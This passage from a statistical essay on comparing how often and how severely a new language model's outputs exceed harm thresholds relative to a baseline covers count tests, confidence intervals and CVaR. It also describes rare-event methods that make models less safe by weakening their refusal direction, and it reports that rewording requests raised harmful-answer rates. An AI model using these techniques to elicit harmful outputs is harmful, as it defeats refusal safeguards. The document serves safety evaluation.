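A tail can also become heavier in the strict sense, with a larger tail index. A simple way to express this is

1 − G = (1 − F)^θ, with θ below 1.

If the baseline's tail falls like x to the power −a, the new model's falls like x to the power −θa. Suppose θ = 0.75. At a threshold that 1% of baseline outputs exceed, about 3.2% of the new model's outputs exceed it, a ratio of 3.2. At a higher threshold that only 0.01% of baseline outputs exceed, 0.1% of the new model's do, a ratio of 10. Because the ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises, Rosenbaum's test eventually detects this change, but slowly.

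To find out how slowly, let u be the chance that a fresh baseline output would beat the baseline's worst score. For a continuous distribution, u behaves like the smallest of m random numbers between 0 and 1, so it is about 1/m. A new output beats the same score with probability u^θ, which averages about Γ(1 + θ) × m^(−θ). (The gamma function, Γ, contributes a factor between 0.88 and 1 here.) With n outputs from each model, the expected number of new outputs above the baseline's worst is therefore about

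Γ(1 + θ) × n^(1 − θ).

For θ = 0.75, the expected number of exceedances is 2.9 with 100 outputs from each model, 7.7 with 5,000 and 29 with a million. Collecting 10,000 times as many outputs increases this number only tenfold.

The square-root change that Stoimenova and Balakrishnan simulated is the case θ = 0.5. Their test that adds the counts beyond the extremes at both ends had 32% power with 10 observations in each sample, 46% with 20, 60% with 40 and 79% with 100. Power kept rising with sample size here, whereas it levels off near 50% when the tail ratio is fixed at ten. Counting from less extreme scores helps only when there are enough data. With 100 observations in each sample, skipping the ten most extreme at each end raised power to 98%, but with 10 observations, skipping one left it at 33% and skipping two at 31%.

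These figures assume that the ordinary scores move too, so they are too optimistic for a change confined to the tail. In the invented model described earlier, the tail falls more slowly only above a score of 10, which 1% of each model's outputs exceed. Only that 1% can contribute to the difference, so n in the formula becomes n/100. With 5,000 outputs from each model, the expected number above the baseline's worst falls from 7.7 to 2.4, and there are five or more only about 17% of the time. Even with a million outputs from each model, the expected number is only about 9.

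A different threshold doesn't help much either. If the threshold is just above 10, the two models exceed it about equally often. If it is much higher, the ratio of the new model's exceedances to the baseline's is larger, but few outputs from either model score that high. The threshold that works best is one that about five baseline outputs and nine new ones exceed, and the typical z there is only about 1. An evaluator with 5,000 outputs from each model would usually miss this change, even though the new model is ten times as likely to score above 1,000.

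### Averages, ranks and counts under a heavy tail

Heavy tails reduce power most in comparisons of average scores. The table uses the example with 50 baseline exceedances and 100 new ones, and assumes that harmless outputs score so close to zero that they hardly affect the average, and that the exceedances start at 10 and have a power-law tail. It shows the expected difference in average score divided by its standard deviation, for increasingly heavy tails.

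| Scores of the exceedances | Comparison of averages | Count test |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Power-law tail, a = 3 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Power-law tail, a = 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Power-law tail, a = 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The new model is exactly twice as likely to exceed any threshold from 10 up in all four rows, so the count test does equally well each time. For the averages, a few enormous scores supply most of the chance variation, and they can fall to either model. When a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the difference between the averages may depend mainly on which model happened to produce the single largest score. (Close to that limit, averages also approach a bell curve very slowly, so the 1.7 is only a rough guide to power.)

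Scores between 0 and 1 cannot vary this much, because their standard deviation is at most 0.5. The problem with averaging such scores is instead that, as shown earlier, the average can fall even while the number of harmful outputs doubles.

The rank-sum test avoids the problem of enormous scores because it counts the largest score only as the highest rank. *Combining the t test and Wilcoxon's rank-sum test* (Neuhäuser, 2015) simulated location shifts with ten observations in each group and compared the rank-sum test with a permutation test on the averages, which shuffles the group labels. The table gives some of the results for two-sided tests at the 5% level.

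| Distribution of the scores | Shift | Power of the rank-sum test | Power of the test on averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 72% | 63% |
| Bell curve with 30% of values from a wider one | 1.67 | 42% | 24% |
| Bell curve with 30% of values from a wider one | 3.33 | 74% | 60% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 60% | 68% |

In the mixed distribution, 70% of values came from a standard bell curve and 30% from a wider one centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 4. The wider curve makes averages much noisier but disturbs ranks less. Comparing averages worked better than comparing ranks for a uniform distribution, which has no long tail. The two tests performed almost equally for a pure bell curve.

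For large samples, the efficiency of the rank-sum test relative to a comparison of averages is 12σ²(∫f²)², where σ² is the variance and ∫f² is the integral of the squared density. According to Neuhäuser, *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1956) derived values of 0.955 for a bell curve and 3 for an exponential distribution. The same formula gives 1.9 for Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. The rank-sum test has an advantage under a heavy tail because a few extreme values can greatly increase the variance, while the integral depends mostly on the middle of the distribution, where most of the values are.

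The rank-sum test can be three times as efficient, as it is for the exponential, without being any better at detecting extreme outputs. Exponential scores cluster just above zero, so a small shift moves many of the lowest new scores above baseline scores and changes their ranks. Harm scores cluster in the same way, and the outputs whose ranks change there are the harmless ones.

Neuhäuser's real example also shows the difference between a rise in typical values and a heavier tail. In a trial with ten patients on a drug and ten on a placebo, reaction times were mostly longer on the drug. The rank-sum test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.036, compared with 0.092 for the permutation test on averages. The longest time was 223 milliseconds on the drug and 219 on the placebo. Only one drug patient exceeded the placebo group's maximum, and at least one would do so half the time if the drug had no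 effect. The ranks are good evidence of a general slowdown, but the data provide almost no evidence about extreme reaction times.

To avoid choosing between the two tests, he takes the larger statistic and shuffles the labels, as with the several Stephenson scores earlier. In the simulations, this combined test was nearly as powerful as the better of its two parts, and in the trial it gave a p-value of 0.039. It is therefore a sensible choice for a location shift when the distribution is unknown. Neither part is suitable for a tail shift, so an evaluator looking for one would do better to apply the same method to counts at several thresholds.

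Applying the same increasing transformation to both models' scores, such as taking logarithms or cubing, can make the tail look much heavier or lighter. But every rank stays the same, and so does every count of exceedances if the threshold is transformed too. For a fixed tail ratio, a heavy tail therefore doesn't reduce the power of a count test.

The simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues include a check of this. They used Weibull distributions, which have heavier tails when the shape parameter is smaller. They multiplied one sample's values by a constant and applied the Stoimenova and Balakrishnan test that adds the counts at the two ends, with 30 observations in each sample. The table gives the power.

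| Weibull shape | Values multiplied by | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (lightest tail) | 3 | 100% |
| 1 (exponential) | 3 | 87% |
| 0.5 (heaviest tail) | 3 | 40% |
| 0.5 (heaviest tail) | 9 | 87% |

Power falls down the first three rows because a threefold increase changes the ranks less when the tail is heavy and the baseline values are already spread over a wider range. The last row confirms that the heavy tail itself doesn't weaken the test. Taking the square root of every value with shape 0.5 produces an exponential distribution and turns a ninefold increase into a threefold one. This leaves the ranks unchanged, so the test has the same power for a ninefold increase with shape 0.5 as for a threefold increase with an exponential distribution.

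Chakraborty and colleagues wanted a test that works in both directions, so they criticise this one for having almost no power when the second sample's values are lower. For a release decision, this one-sided behaviour is an advantage.

Tests designed to detect changes in both location and spread don't solve the problem of tail shifts. Park and Kim (2026) note in *A nonparametric two-sample test using a parametric integral probability metric* that rank-sum tests can lose power when distributions differ by more than a location shift, and point to alternatives such as the Lepage test. The Lepage test adds the squares of two z-scores, one from the rank-sum test and one from the Ansari–Bradley test, which ranks values by how close they are to either end of the combined list. Hussain and Tsagris replaced the variance estimates in both parts, which improved the test's power by 10–25% in simulations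 with right-skewed data.

In the 50-against-100 example, however, the Ansari–Bradley part, like the rank-sum part, gives a z of only about 0.9. The sum of their squares is about 1.5, below the 6.0 needed for significance at the 5% level. The Ansari–Bradley ranks change steadily from the ends of the list to its middle, so nearly all the chance variation again comes from the order of the 9,850 ordinary outputs, and better variance estimates can't remove it.

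Insensitivity to the scale can also make a test miss increases in severity. If a new output already scores above every baseline output, making it a thousand times more harmful changes neither its rank nor the number of new outputs that exceed a given baseline score. A count test can therefore be fully powered to detect more frequent harm but have no power to detect that the worst outputs have become worse.

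## How many outputs are needed, and what a non-significant result shows

An evaluator who decides on the smallest tail ratio worth detecting can work out how many outputs a count test needs. Suppose each model supplies the same number of outputs, the baseline produces b exceedances on average, and the new model produces cb. The average excess is (c − 1)b. The variance of a count of rare, independent events is about equal to its average, so the standard deviation of the excess is about √((c + 1)b). A one-sided test at the 5% level needs an excess of 1.645 standard deviations. For the excess to clear that bar 80% of the time, its average has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations higher. Setting (c − 1)b equal to (1.645 + 0.842) × √((c + 1)b) and solving gives

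b = 6.18 × (c + 1) / (c − 1)².

| Tail ratio to detect | Baseline exceedances needed (formula) | With the exact test | Outputs per model if the baseline rate is 1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 62 | 65 | 6,200 | 620,000 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 620 | 62,000 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 230 | 23,000 |

The exact test needs slightly more outputs because its count can only be a whole number. The last two columns use the formula and assume independent outputs. If several outputs share a prompt, the evaluator also has to account for that clustering.

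The number of exceedances needed for a given power doesn't depend on how rare they are, so if the baseline rate is a hundred times lower, the test needs a hundred times as many outputs. It also needs more outputs when the new model's rate is closer to the old one's, because the excess shrinks while the chance variation hardly changes.

Evaluators rarely know the baseline rate in advance. If they plan for 1% and the true rate is 0.3%, they will get fewer than a third of the exceedances they wanted. They can avoid this by collecting outputs from the two models in pairs and stopping when the total reaches 60 exceedances. The test is then significant if the new model has at least 37 of them, which happens about 83% of the time when its tail ratio is 2. Stopping this way doesn't raise the false-positive rate, provided the decision to stop uses only the total and nobody looks at how the exceedances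 divide between the models.

A large archive of baseline outputs also reduces the number of outputs needed from the new model. If the archive makes the baseline's rate practically known, detecting a doubling from 1% takes only about 900 outputs from the new model, instead of 1,900. The archive has to use the same prompts, settings and version of the judge as the new test.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

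Suppose the baseline exceeds the threshold in 1 of every 1,000 outputs and the new model in 2 of every 1,000. With 5,000 outputs from each, they average 5 and 10 exceedances, and the exact test is significant only about 28% of the time. In the other 72% of evaluations, an evaluator could truthfully report "no significant increase in harmful outputs" about a model whose rate of exceedances had doubled. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, running a smaller evaluation would make it easier for such a model to pass.

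A confidence interval for the tail ratio shows which ratios are consistent with an evaluation's results. With rare exceedances and equal samples, each exceedance comes from the new model with probability c/(1 + c), as shown earlier. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) uses this split to compare the defect rates of two lumber suppliers. The evaluator finds an exact interval for the new model's share of the exceedances and converts each endpoint s into a tail ratio of s/(1 − s). *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals applied to the error evaluation* (2009) sets out this conversion. If the samples differ in size, the evaluator also multiplies each ratio by m/n.

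Suppose the baseline has 4 exceedances and the new model has 7. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least 7 heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin, which is 562/2,048, or 27%. To find the upper limit on the tail ratio, the evaluator raises the new model's assumed share of exceedances until the probability of 7 or fewer out of 11 falls to 5%. That share is 0.865, which gives a tail ratio of 0.865/0.135, or 6.4. Lowering the share until the probability of 7 or more falls to 5% gives a lower limit of 0.54. The data are therefore compatible with the new model being anywhere from about half as likely to about six times as likely as the baseline to exceed the threshold.

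| Baseline exceedances | New exceedances | One-sided p-value | 90% interval for the tail ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 27% | 0.54 to 6.4 |
| 40 | 70 | 0.3% | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 26 | 26 | 55% | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 12.5% | 0.58 to infinity |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 to infinity |

The table uses 90% intervals because each end is then a one-sided 95% limit. The lower end lies above 1 exactly when the one-sided count test is significant at the 5% level. (Most software prints 95% intervals by default, and the one for 4 against 7 runs from 0.44 to 8.1.)

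The results in the first and third rows are both non-significant, but they would justify very different decisions. The third is fairly good evidence that the new model's tail isn't twice as heavy as the old model's, while the first is almost no evidence either way. Reporting only the p-values would hide this difference.

When both models answered the same prompts, the interval for the tail ratio should account for prompts where both exceeded the threshold. In the earlier example with 50 and 100 exceedances, both models exceeded it on 30 prompts, only the baseline did on 20, and only the new model did on 70. Applying the method to 20 and 70 gives an interval around 3.5, which is not the tail ratio. Using 50 and 100 instead centers the interval on the tail ratio, 2, but makes it wider than necessary because the calculation ignores the overlap. A better approximation takes the logarithm of the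 ratio and gives it a variance of (20 + 70)/(50 × 100), or 0.018, which produces a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.6.

### Ruling out a large increase

A developer who wants to claim that a new model is no worse has to reverse the test. The null hypothesis becomes that the new model's tail is heavier by at least some stated ratio, and the evaluator tries to reject it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It works as follows:

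1. Before collecting data, choose the largest tail ratio that would be tolerable, say 2.
2. Count both models' exceedances. At a ratio of 2, each would come from the new model with probability 2/3.
3. Calculate the probability that the new model would have as few exceedances as it did, or fewer, if its share really were 2/3.
4. If that probability is at most 5%, conclude that the ratio is below 2.

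This is the same as checking that the upper end of the 90% interval is below 2. With 26 exceedances from each model, the probability in step 3 is about 0.8%, so the new model passes. It would still pass with up to 28 of the 52 exceedances. With 4 exceedances against 7, it fails, even though the ordinary test found no difference.

If the models are equally harmful, an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio of 2 takes about 26 exceedances from each model. Let K be the total number of exceedances. The new model's expected count is K/2, compared with 2K/3 if the ratio were 2, a gap of K/6. This gap has to cover 1.645 standard deviations at a share of 2/3 (0.471√K each) plus 0.842 standard deviations at a share of 1/2 (0.5√K each). Then √K = 6 × (0.775 + 0.421) ≈ 7.2, and K is about 52. The exact test requires about 29 from each model because counts are whole numbers. At a baseline rate of 1%, the formula's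 26 exceedances mean 2,600 outputs per model, and at 0.01% they mean 260,000.

Ruling out a ratio of 1.5 instead takes about 75 exceedances from each model. The requirement also rises if the new model is slightly worse than the old one. If the true ratio is 1.3, ruling out a ratio of 2 takes about 60 baseline exceedances, compared with only about 8 if the new model is half as likely to exceed the threshold. Models close to the limit therefore require the most data, and a developer who runs too small an evaluation fails, which seems the right incentive for a release decision.

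A large evaluation can show that a new model is worse than the old one but still tolerable. With 1,000 baseline exceedances and 1,100 new ones, the one-sided p-value for an increase is about 1.5%, but the ratio is clearly below 2. Deciding whether a 10% increase matters requires a judgement about harm and scale, which neither test provides. The tolerable ratio should also depend on the baseline rate, since doubling a rate of one in a million adds far fewer harmful outputs than doubling a rate of one in a hundred.

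### When there are no exceedances

If each output has probability p of exceeding the threshold, the probability that n independent outputs all stay below it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3.0. An evaluator who sees no exceedances in n outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 5,000 outputs, the bound is 0.06%. A bound of one in a million would require three million outputs with no exceedances.

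The exact interval for a count gives the same bound, and *Calculation of sample size guaranteeing the required width* (2018) implements it in a short program. For a two-sided 95% interval, however, the program gives an upper limit of 3.7/n, because it assigns half of the 5% error to the lower limit, which cannot matter when the count is zero.

If neither model produces an output above the threshold, the upper bound on the exceedance rate is the same for both, but there is no information about the ratio between their rates. The method for the tail ratio relies on how the exceedances are split between the models, and here there are none. For example, if the baseline exceeds the threshold once in a million outputs and the new model once in 10,000, the new model is a hundred times as likely to produce such an output. Yet in an evaluation with 5,000 outputs from each, there is a 60% chance that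 neither model produces any.

If the baseline has no exceedances but the new model has some, the data give a lower limit for the ratio of the new model's rate to the baseline's, but no upper limit. The lower limit is 0.58 if the new model has three exceedances and 1.2 if it has five. If a new model has no exceedances in an absolute safety test, reporting "below 0.06%" is more honest than reporting "no change".

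### Sampling from a less safe version

Some harms are too rare to measure by counting them in any realistic number of outputs. If the baseline produces one harmful output in a million, detecting a doubling takes about 19 million outputs from each model. Such rates still matter after release. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At a rate of one in a million, that would mean more than 2,500 harmful replies a day.

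Importance sampling addresses the shortage of harmful outputs by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model. It weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of outputs sampled.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, the less safe version does so once in five, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the less safe version. In 500 outputs from the less safe version, about 100 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/2,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. Five hundred outputs from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers.

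Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five small open models and 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They made each model less safe by weakening the direction in its internal activity associated with refusing. Too strong a change would have made the weights erratic, so they blended the altered model with the original. They also had the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest, so that the later words did not affect the weight. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

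To check the estimates, they drew 10,000 ordinary outputs for every request. These samples revealed a difference between the tails of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that a smaller test had missed. When each model gave a single answer per request, always choosing the likeliest next word, both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 answers per request, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

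Estimates from 1,000 importance-sampled outputs generally agreed with the brute-force rates. Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. They also had another model, Grok-3, rewrite the requests and, for each request, selected the rewrite with the highest estimated risk. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the selected rewrites were riskier. In 100 outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of them, compared with 11% of the original requests.

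The brute-force check is weakest for the rarest harms, where the method is most needed. Finding one harmful output in 10,000 samples is compatible with any true rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which brute force found nothing, which can make accurate estimates look too low. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has only a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its brute-force rate will be at least ten times too high. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated rate was 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

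Rewording that request raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. Two models could therefore rank differently on another wording of the same request, however precise the estimates are.

### Harmful outputs that the less safe version misses

The accuracy of importance sampling depends on how evenly the less safe version raises the probability of different harmful outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If the less safe version produces harm with probability r, and N is the number of outputs, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true rate is

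[(1 − r)/r + D/r] / N.

D measures how unevenly the version amplifies harmful outputs, and it is zero if all of them become more likely by the same factor. In the example above, r is 0.2 and D is zero, so 500 outputs give a standard error of about 9% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million outputs for the same precision. Angell and colleagues report far smaller gains, presumably in part because real amplification is uneven. With the same r and a harm this rare, a twentyfold gain would mean a D of about 99.

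The evaluator cannot safely estimate D from the same outputs. Suppose the original model produces two kinds of harmful answer, each once in 20,000 attempts. The less safe version gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in 10,000. There is a 95% chance that 500 outputs contain none of the second kind. The estimate is then about half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 9%. In the remaining cases, a single answer of the second kind has a weight of 0.5 and makes the estimate about ten times too high. Almost any single estimate is therefore wrong, even though the method is unbiased and its estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions.

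Yang and colleagues try to limit this problem by training a temporary copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They tested this method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Their validation covers much rarer events than Angell and colleagues' does, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, because they chose events whose probabilities they could estimate independently. These events, such as the presence of particular tokens (the word fragments that models write in), are easier to verify than harm.

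For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. After training, it used only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the reference value, averaged over events, which is a factor of about 16. That precision is impressive for so few samples and enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but far from enough to detect a doubling.

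Weighted Ensemble, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, samples every word from the original model, so it doesn't need a less safe version of that model. It pauses the model partway through its answers and generates more continuations of those that look likely to end in harm. Suppose 100 partial answers each start with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The method replaces those two with 50 copies, which share their combined weight of 0.02, and thins the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. If five of the 50 copies end in harm, and none of the other answers do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.02/50, or 0.2%.

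Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator sorts the partial answers, though a poor sorting rule makes it noisier. The same samples also give unbiased estimates if the evaluator later changes the definition of harm, whereas a less safe version of the model built for one definition may rarely produce outputs that count as harmful under another.

### Climbing through successive thresholds

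Another family of methods reaches a high threshold in stages. For thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃, the probability of exceeding the highest is

P(above t₁) × P(above t₂, given above t₁) × P(above t₃, given above t₂).

The probability of a very harmful output can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, each the chance of reaching a higher level of harm given that the previous level was reached. Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample even if the product is tiny. The evaluator scores an initial set of cases, keeps the worst tenth, makes small changes to those cases to generate more that are at least as bad, and repeats.

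*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts, using a method called RareTrap that needs only a model's answers, not its weights. It measures overlong and repetitive answers instead of harmful content. In a run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced answers of at least 492 tokens. A tenth of the next set reached 1,022 tokens, and a tenth of the set after that reached 2,243. In the final set, 23.3% reached the target of 6,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 0.0233%. The run used 3,700 answers, and the same number of ordinary answers would be expected to contain about one of at least 6,000 tokens.

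If all the prompts at each stage were independent, the standard error of that estimate would be about 17% of its value. The real error must be larger, because the method makes most prompts by altering others. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four configurations, running RareTrap five times in each. In every configuration, the average of the five runs fell inside the ordinary sample's 95% interval, as did most single runs. They acknowledge that this doesn't validate their estimates for substantially rarer events.

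The prompts in that study were strings of tokens generated at random using a second language model. Changing the second model sometimes changed the estimated probability by a factor of nearly 100. The probabilities therefore don't predict what users will see, and the old and new models can be compared only if their prompts come from the same distribution.

Harm scores also suit this staged method less well than answer lengths do. If a judge gives 99% of outputs a score of zero, the method can't pick out the worst tenth to keep, and Eshra and colleagues note that ties can bias the estimate at each stage. Yang and colleagues point out that yes-or-no harms, such as an agent deleting important data, may have no natural score for coming close.

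Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, search through a model's internal activity instead of its prompts. They estimated the chance that small transformers would choose particular next tokens, with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Some importance-sampling methods often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability as zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

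When comparing two models, overestimating the baseline's rate makes the new model look safer, so a bias is harmless only if it multiplies both rates by the same factor. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a cautious audit of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates, which is sensible for one model but doesn't carry over to comparisons.

### Comparing two estimated rates

To compare two models by any of these methods, the evaluator divides one estimated rate by the other, takes the logarithm, and divides by its standard error. If the relative standard errors of the two estimates are e₁ and e₂, and both are fairly small, then

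z = ln(new rate / baseline rate) / √(e₁² + e₂²).

For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the one-sided 5% level, ln 2 = 0.693 must be 2.487 times the denominator, so each estimate needs a relative standard error of about 20%. Importance sampling would need about 100 outputs to reach this in the first example, where D was zero, but about 13,000 if D were 99.

This z-score lacks the exact, distribution-free guarantee of the count tests because it relies on standard errors estimated from the samples. Those can be far too small when the less safe version has missed a kind of harmful answer. For example, the estimated rate for the model with two kinds of harmful answer is usually half the true one. If that model were compared with a second that has the same true overall rate but gives only the first kind, the second would typically look twice as harmful, with a z of about 5.5.

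Repeating the whole procedure restores part of the guarantee. If the evaluator runs it independently several times on each model, including the construction of the less safe version, two identical models would produce interchangeable estimates. With five runs each, the chance that every estimate for the new model would be higher than every estimate for the baseline is 1 in 252 if the models are identical. But this only tests whether the models are identical. It wouldn't have prevented the error above, because those two models differ, just not in their overall rate of harm.

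It is safer to use these methods to find prompts worth testing. The evaluator can estimate the risk of many prompts for both models, keep those where either estimate is high, and draw fresh ordinary outputs from both models on all of them. Harmful outputs may then be common enough to count, and the evaluator can again use an exact test, though its result applies only to the selected prompts.

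## Comparing the severity and shape of the tails

The number of exceedances does not change if the new model's harmful outputs become worse but no more common. To detect such a change, the evaluator can compare only the harm scores above the threshold. Both models need the same threshold, because a higher threshold for one would make its harmful outputs look more severe even if they were no worse.

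### Ranking the exceedances

Suppose 4 of 5,000 baseline outputs and 10 of 5,000 new ones exceed the threshold. The evaluator runs the rank-sum test on these 14 scores alone. Sorted from least to most harmful, the baseline's four have ranks 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the five worst outputs are all from the new model. If the two models' exceedances are equally severe, the baseline's four are equally likely to have any of the C(14, 4) = 1,001 possible sets of ranks. The baseline's ranks add up to 19, and 71 of the possible sets add up to 19 or less, so the p-value is 71/1,001, or 7.1%.

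The severity test treats the counts of 4 and 10 as fixed, so it remains valid even if the new model exceeds the threshold much more often. The count test uses only how the 14 exceedances split between the models, and its p-value for 10 or more coming from the new model is 9.0%.

If the models do not differ, the counts carry no information about the ranks, so the two p-values are independent and the evaluator can combine them by Fisher's method (a different procedure from Fisher's exact test). Their product, q, is 0.090 × 0.071 = 0.0064. The probability that two independent p-values have a product this small is

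q × (1 − ln q) = 0.0064 × 6.06 ≈ 3.9%.

The combined result is significant at the 5% level, although neither test is significant alone. But it doesn't show whether frequency or severity changed, and it can also be significant for a new model with fewer, more severe exceedances. An evaluator who needs to know which changed can instead run each test at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% or less. In this example, neither test would be significant at that level.

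The table shows the results of both tests on the invented models from the first section. Each model has 5,000 outputs, and 50 of the baseline model's outputs score above 10.

| Change in the new model | Typical z, count above 10 | Typical z, ranks of the exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many exceedances | 4.1 | 0 |
| Each exceedance twice as far above 10 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Slower fall (a = 1.5) | 0 | 1.2 |
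| Half as many exceedances, slower fall | −2.9 | 1.0 |

Each test misses differences that the other detects. The severity test is weak in the last two rows because most exceedances lie just above 10, where the two tails are still similar. Using Savage scores instead of plain ranks raises the 1.2 to about 1.4.

A severity result can mislead if it is reported without the number of exceedances. Suppose a new model produces the same 50 exceedances as the baseline, plus 50 more that are all milder than those. A randomly chosen exceedance from the new model is then more severe than a randomly chosen baseline one only 25% of the time, and the severity z is about −5. The new model's exceedances are milder on average, but it produces just as many of the worst ones as the baseline. Something like this may have happened with Claude Fable 5.1, whose additional harmful responses were often mild.

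If several of a model's exceedances come from one prompt, the evaluator can keep one of them at random. If many exceedances share the maximum score, ranking them by score fails, but people can rank the outputs directly without seeing the models' names.

### The average of the worst outputs

CVaR combines frequency and severity in one number. To estimate it for the worst 1% of 5,000 outputs, the evaluator averages the 50 highest scores. Each model therefore has its own cut-off score.

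For the invented baseline, the worst 1% of outputs average 20. The average is 28 for the model with twice as many exceedances, and 30 for both the model with doubled distances and the model whose tail falls more slowly. The model with half as many exceedances and a slower fall averages at most 20, so it looks no worse than the baseline. But its worst 0.1% of outputs average 88, compared with 63 for the baseline. The choice of fraction therefore matters in the same way as the choice of threshold, and the evaluator should fix the fraction in advance.

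Two common ways to compare CVaRs are the label shuffle within prompts described earlier, with both CVaRs recalculated after each shuffle, and the bootstrap. In the bootstrap, the evaluator randomly draws prompts with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps both models' outputs to each drawn prompt, and recalculates the difference in CVaR. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate confidence interval.

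A few extreme scores can dominate either comparison. In the invented baseline, the largest of 50 exceedances is above 218 in one evaluation out of ten, and it then contributes more than 4 points to an average of about 20. A bootstrap sample omits the worst observed output 37% of the time and can never contain a worse one. If the original sample lacks the rarest outputs, the bootstrap interval will be too narrow. The variance is infinite here (a = 2), which makes the ordinary bootstrap unreliable however many outputs the evaluator collects.

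*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models scored each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. To combine the four scores, it converts each score h to −ln(1 − h) and adds the results. This stretches the top of the scale, so 0.9 becomes 2.3, 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 1 becomes 13.8 (a small constant in the formula keeps it finite).

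The worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, so a single score of 1 adds about 0.3 to a model's CVaR. The CVaRs ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B, whose 95% interval was 6.9 to 10.2. Abhishek and colleagues bootstrapped the differences over prompts and could separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models.

The paper concludes that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, but its published figures don't support this. Among models whose averages are within 10% of each other, the CVaRs differ by at most 13%. Ranking by CVaR or by average gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and their intervals overlap widely. The paper's example of a "decision flip" is GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat, but they rank seventh and eighth on both measures. The 95% interval for the difference between their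 CVaRs runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so their order could also be due to chance.

The scores have other weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test. Refusing to answer lowers a model's measured risk, and no humans checked the judges' scores. The study shows that evaluators can compare CVaRs using fewer than a thousand prompts when models differ greatly, but successive versions of one model may differ much less.

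### Comparing every fraction at once

Evaluators can avoid choosing a single fraction by asking whether one model is at least as harmful as the other at every fraction. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. In the first-order version, one model is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given score. In the second-order version, one model's CVaR is at least as high as the other's at every fraction. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but not the reverse.

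Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. According to Zhou's *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), they argued that average win rates, which measure how often one model's answer beats another's, overrate risky models. They instead ranked models with dominance tests on CVaR, and these rankings differed from the win-rate rankings on a toxicity benchmark and on a set of general instructions.

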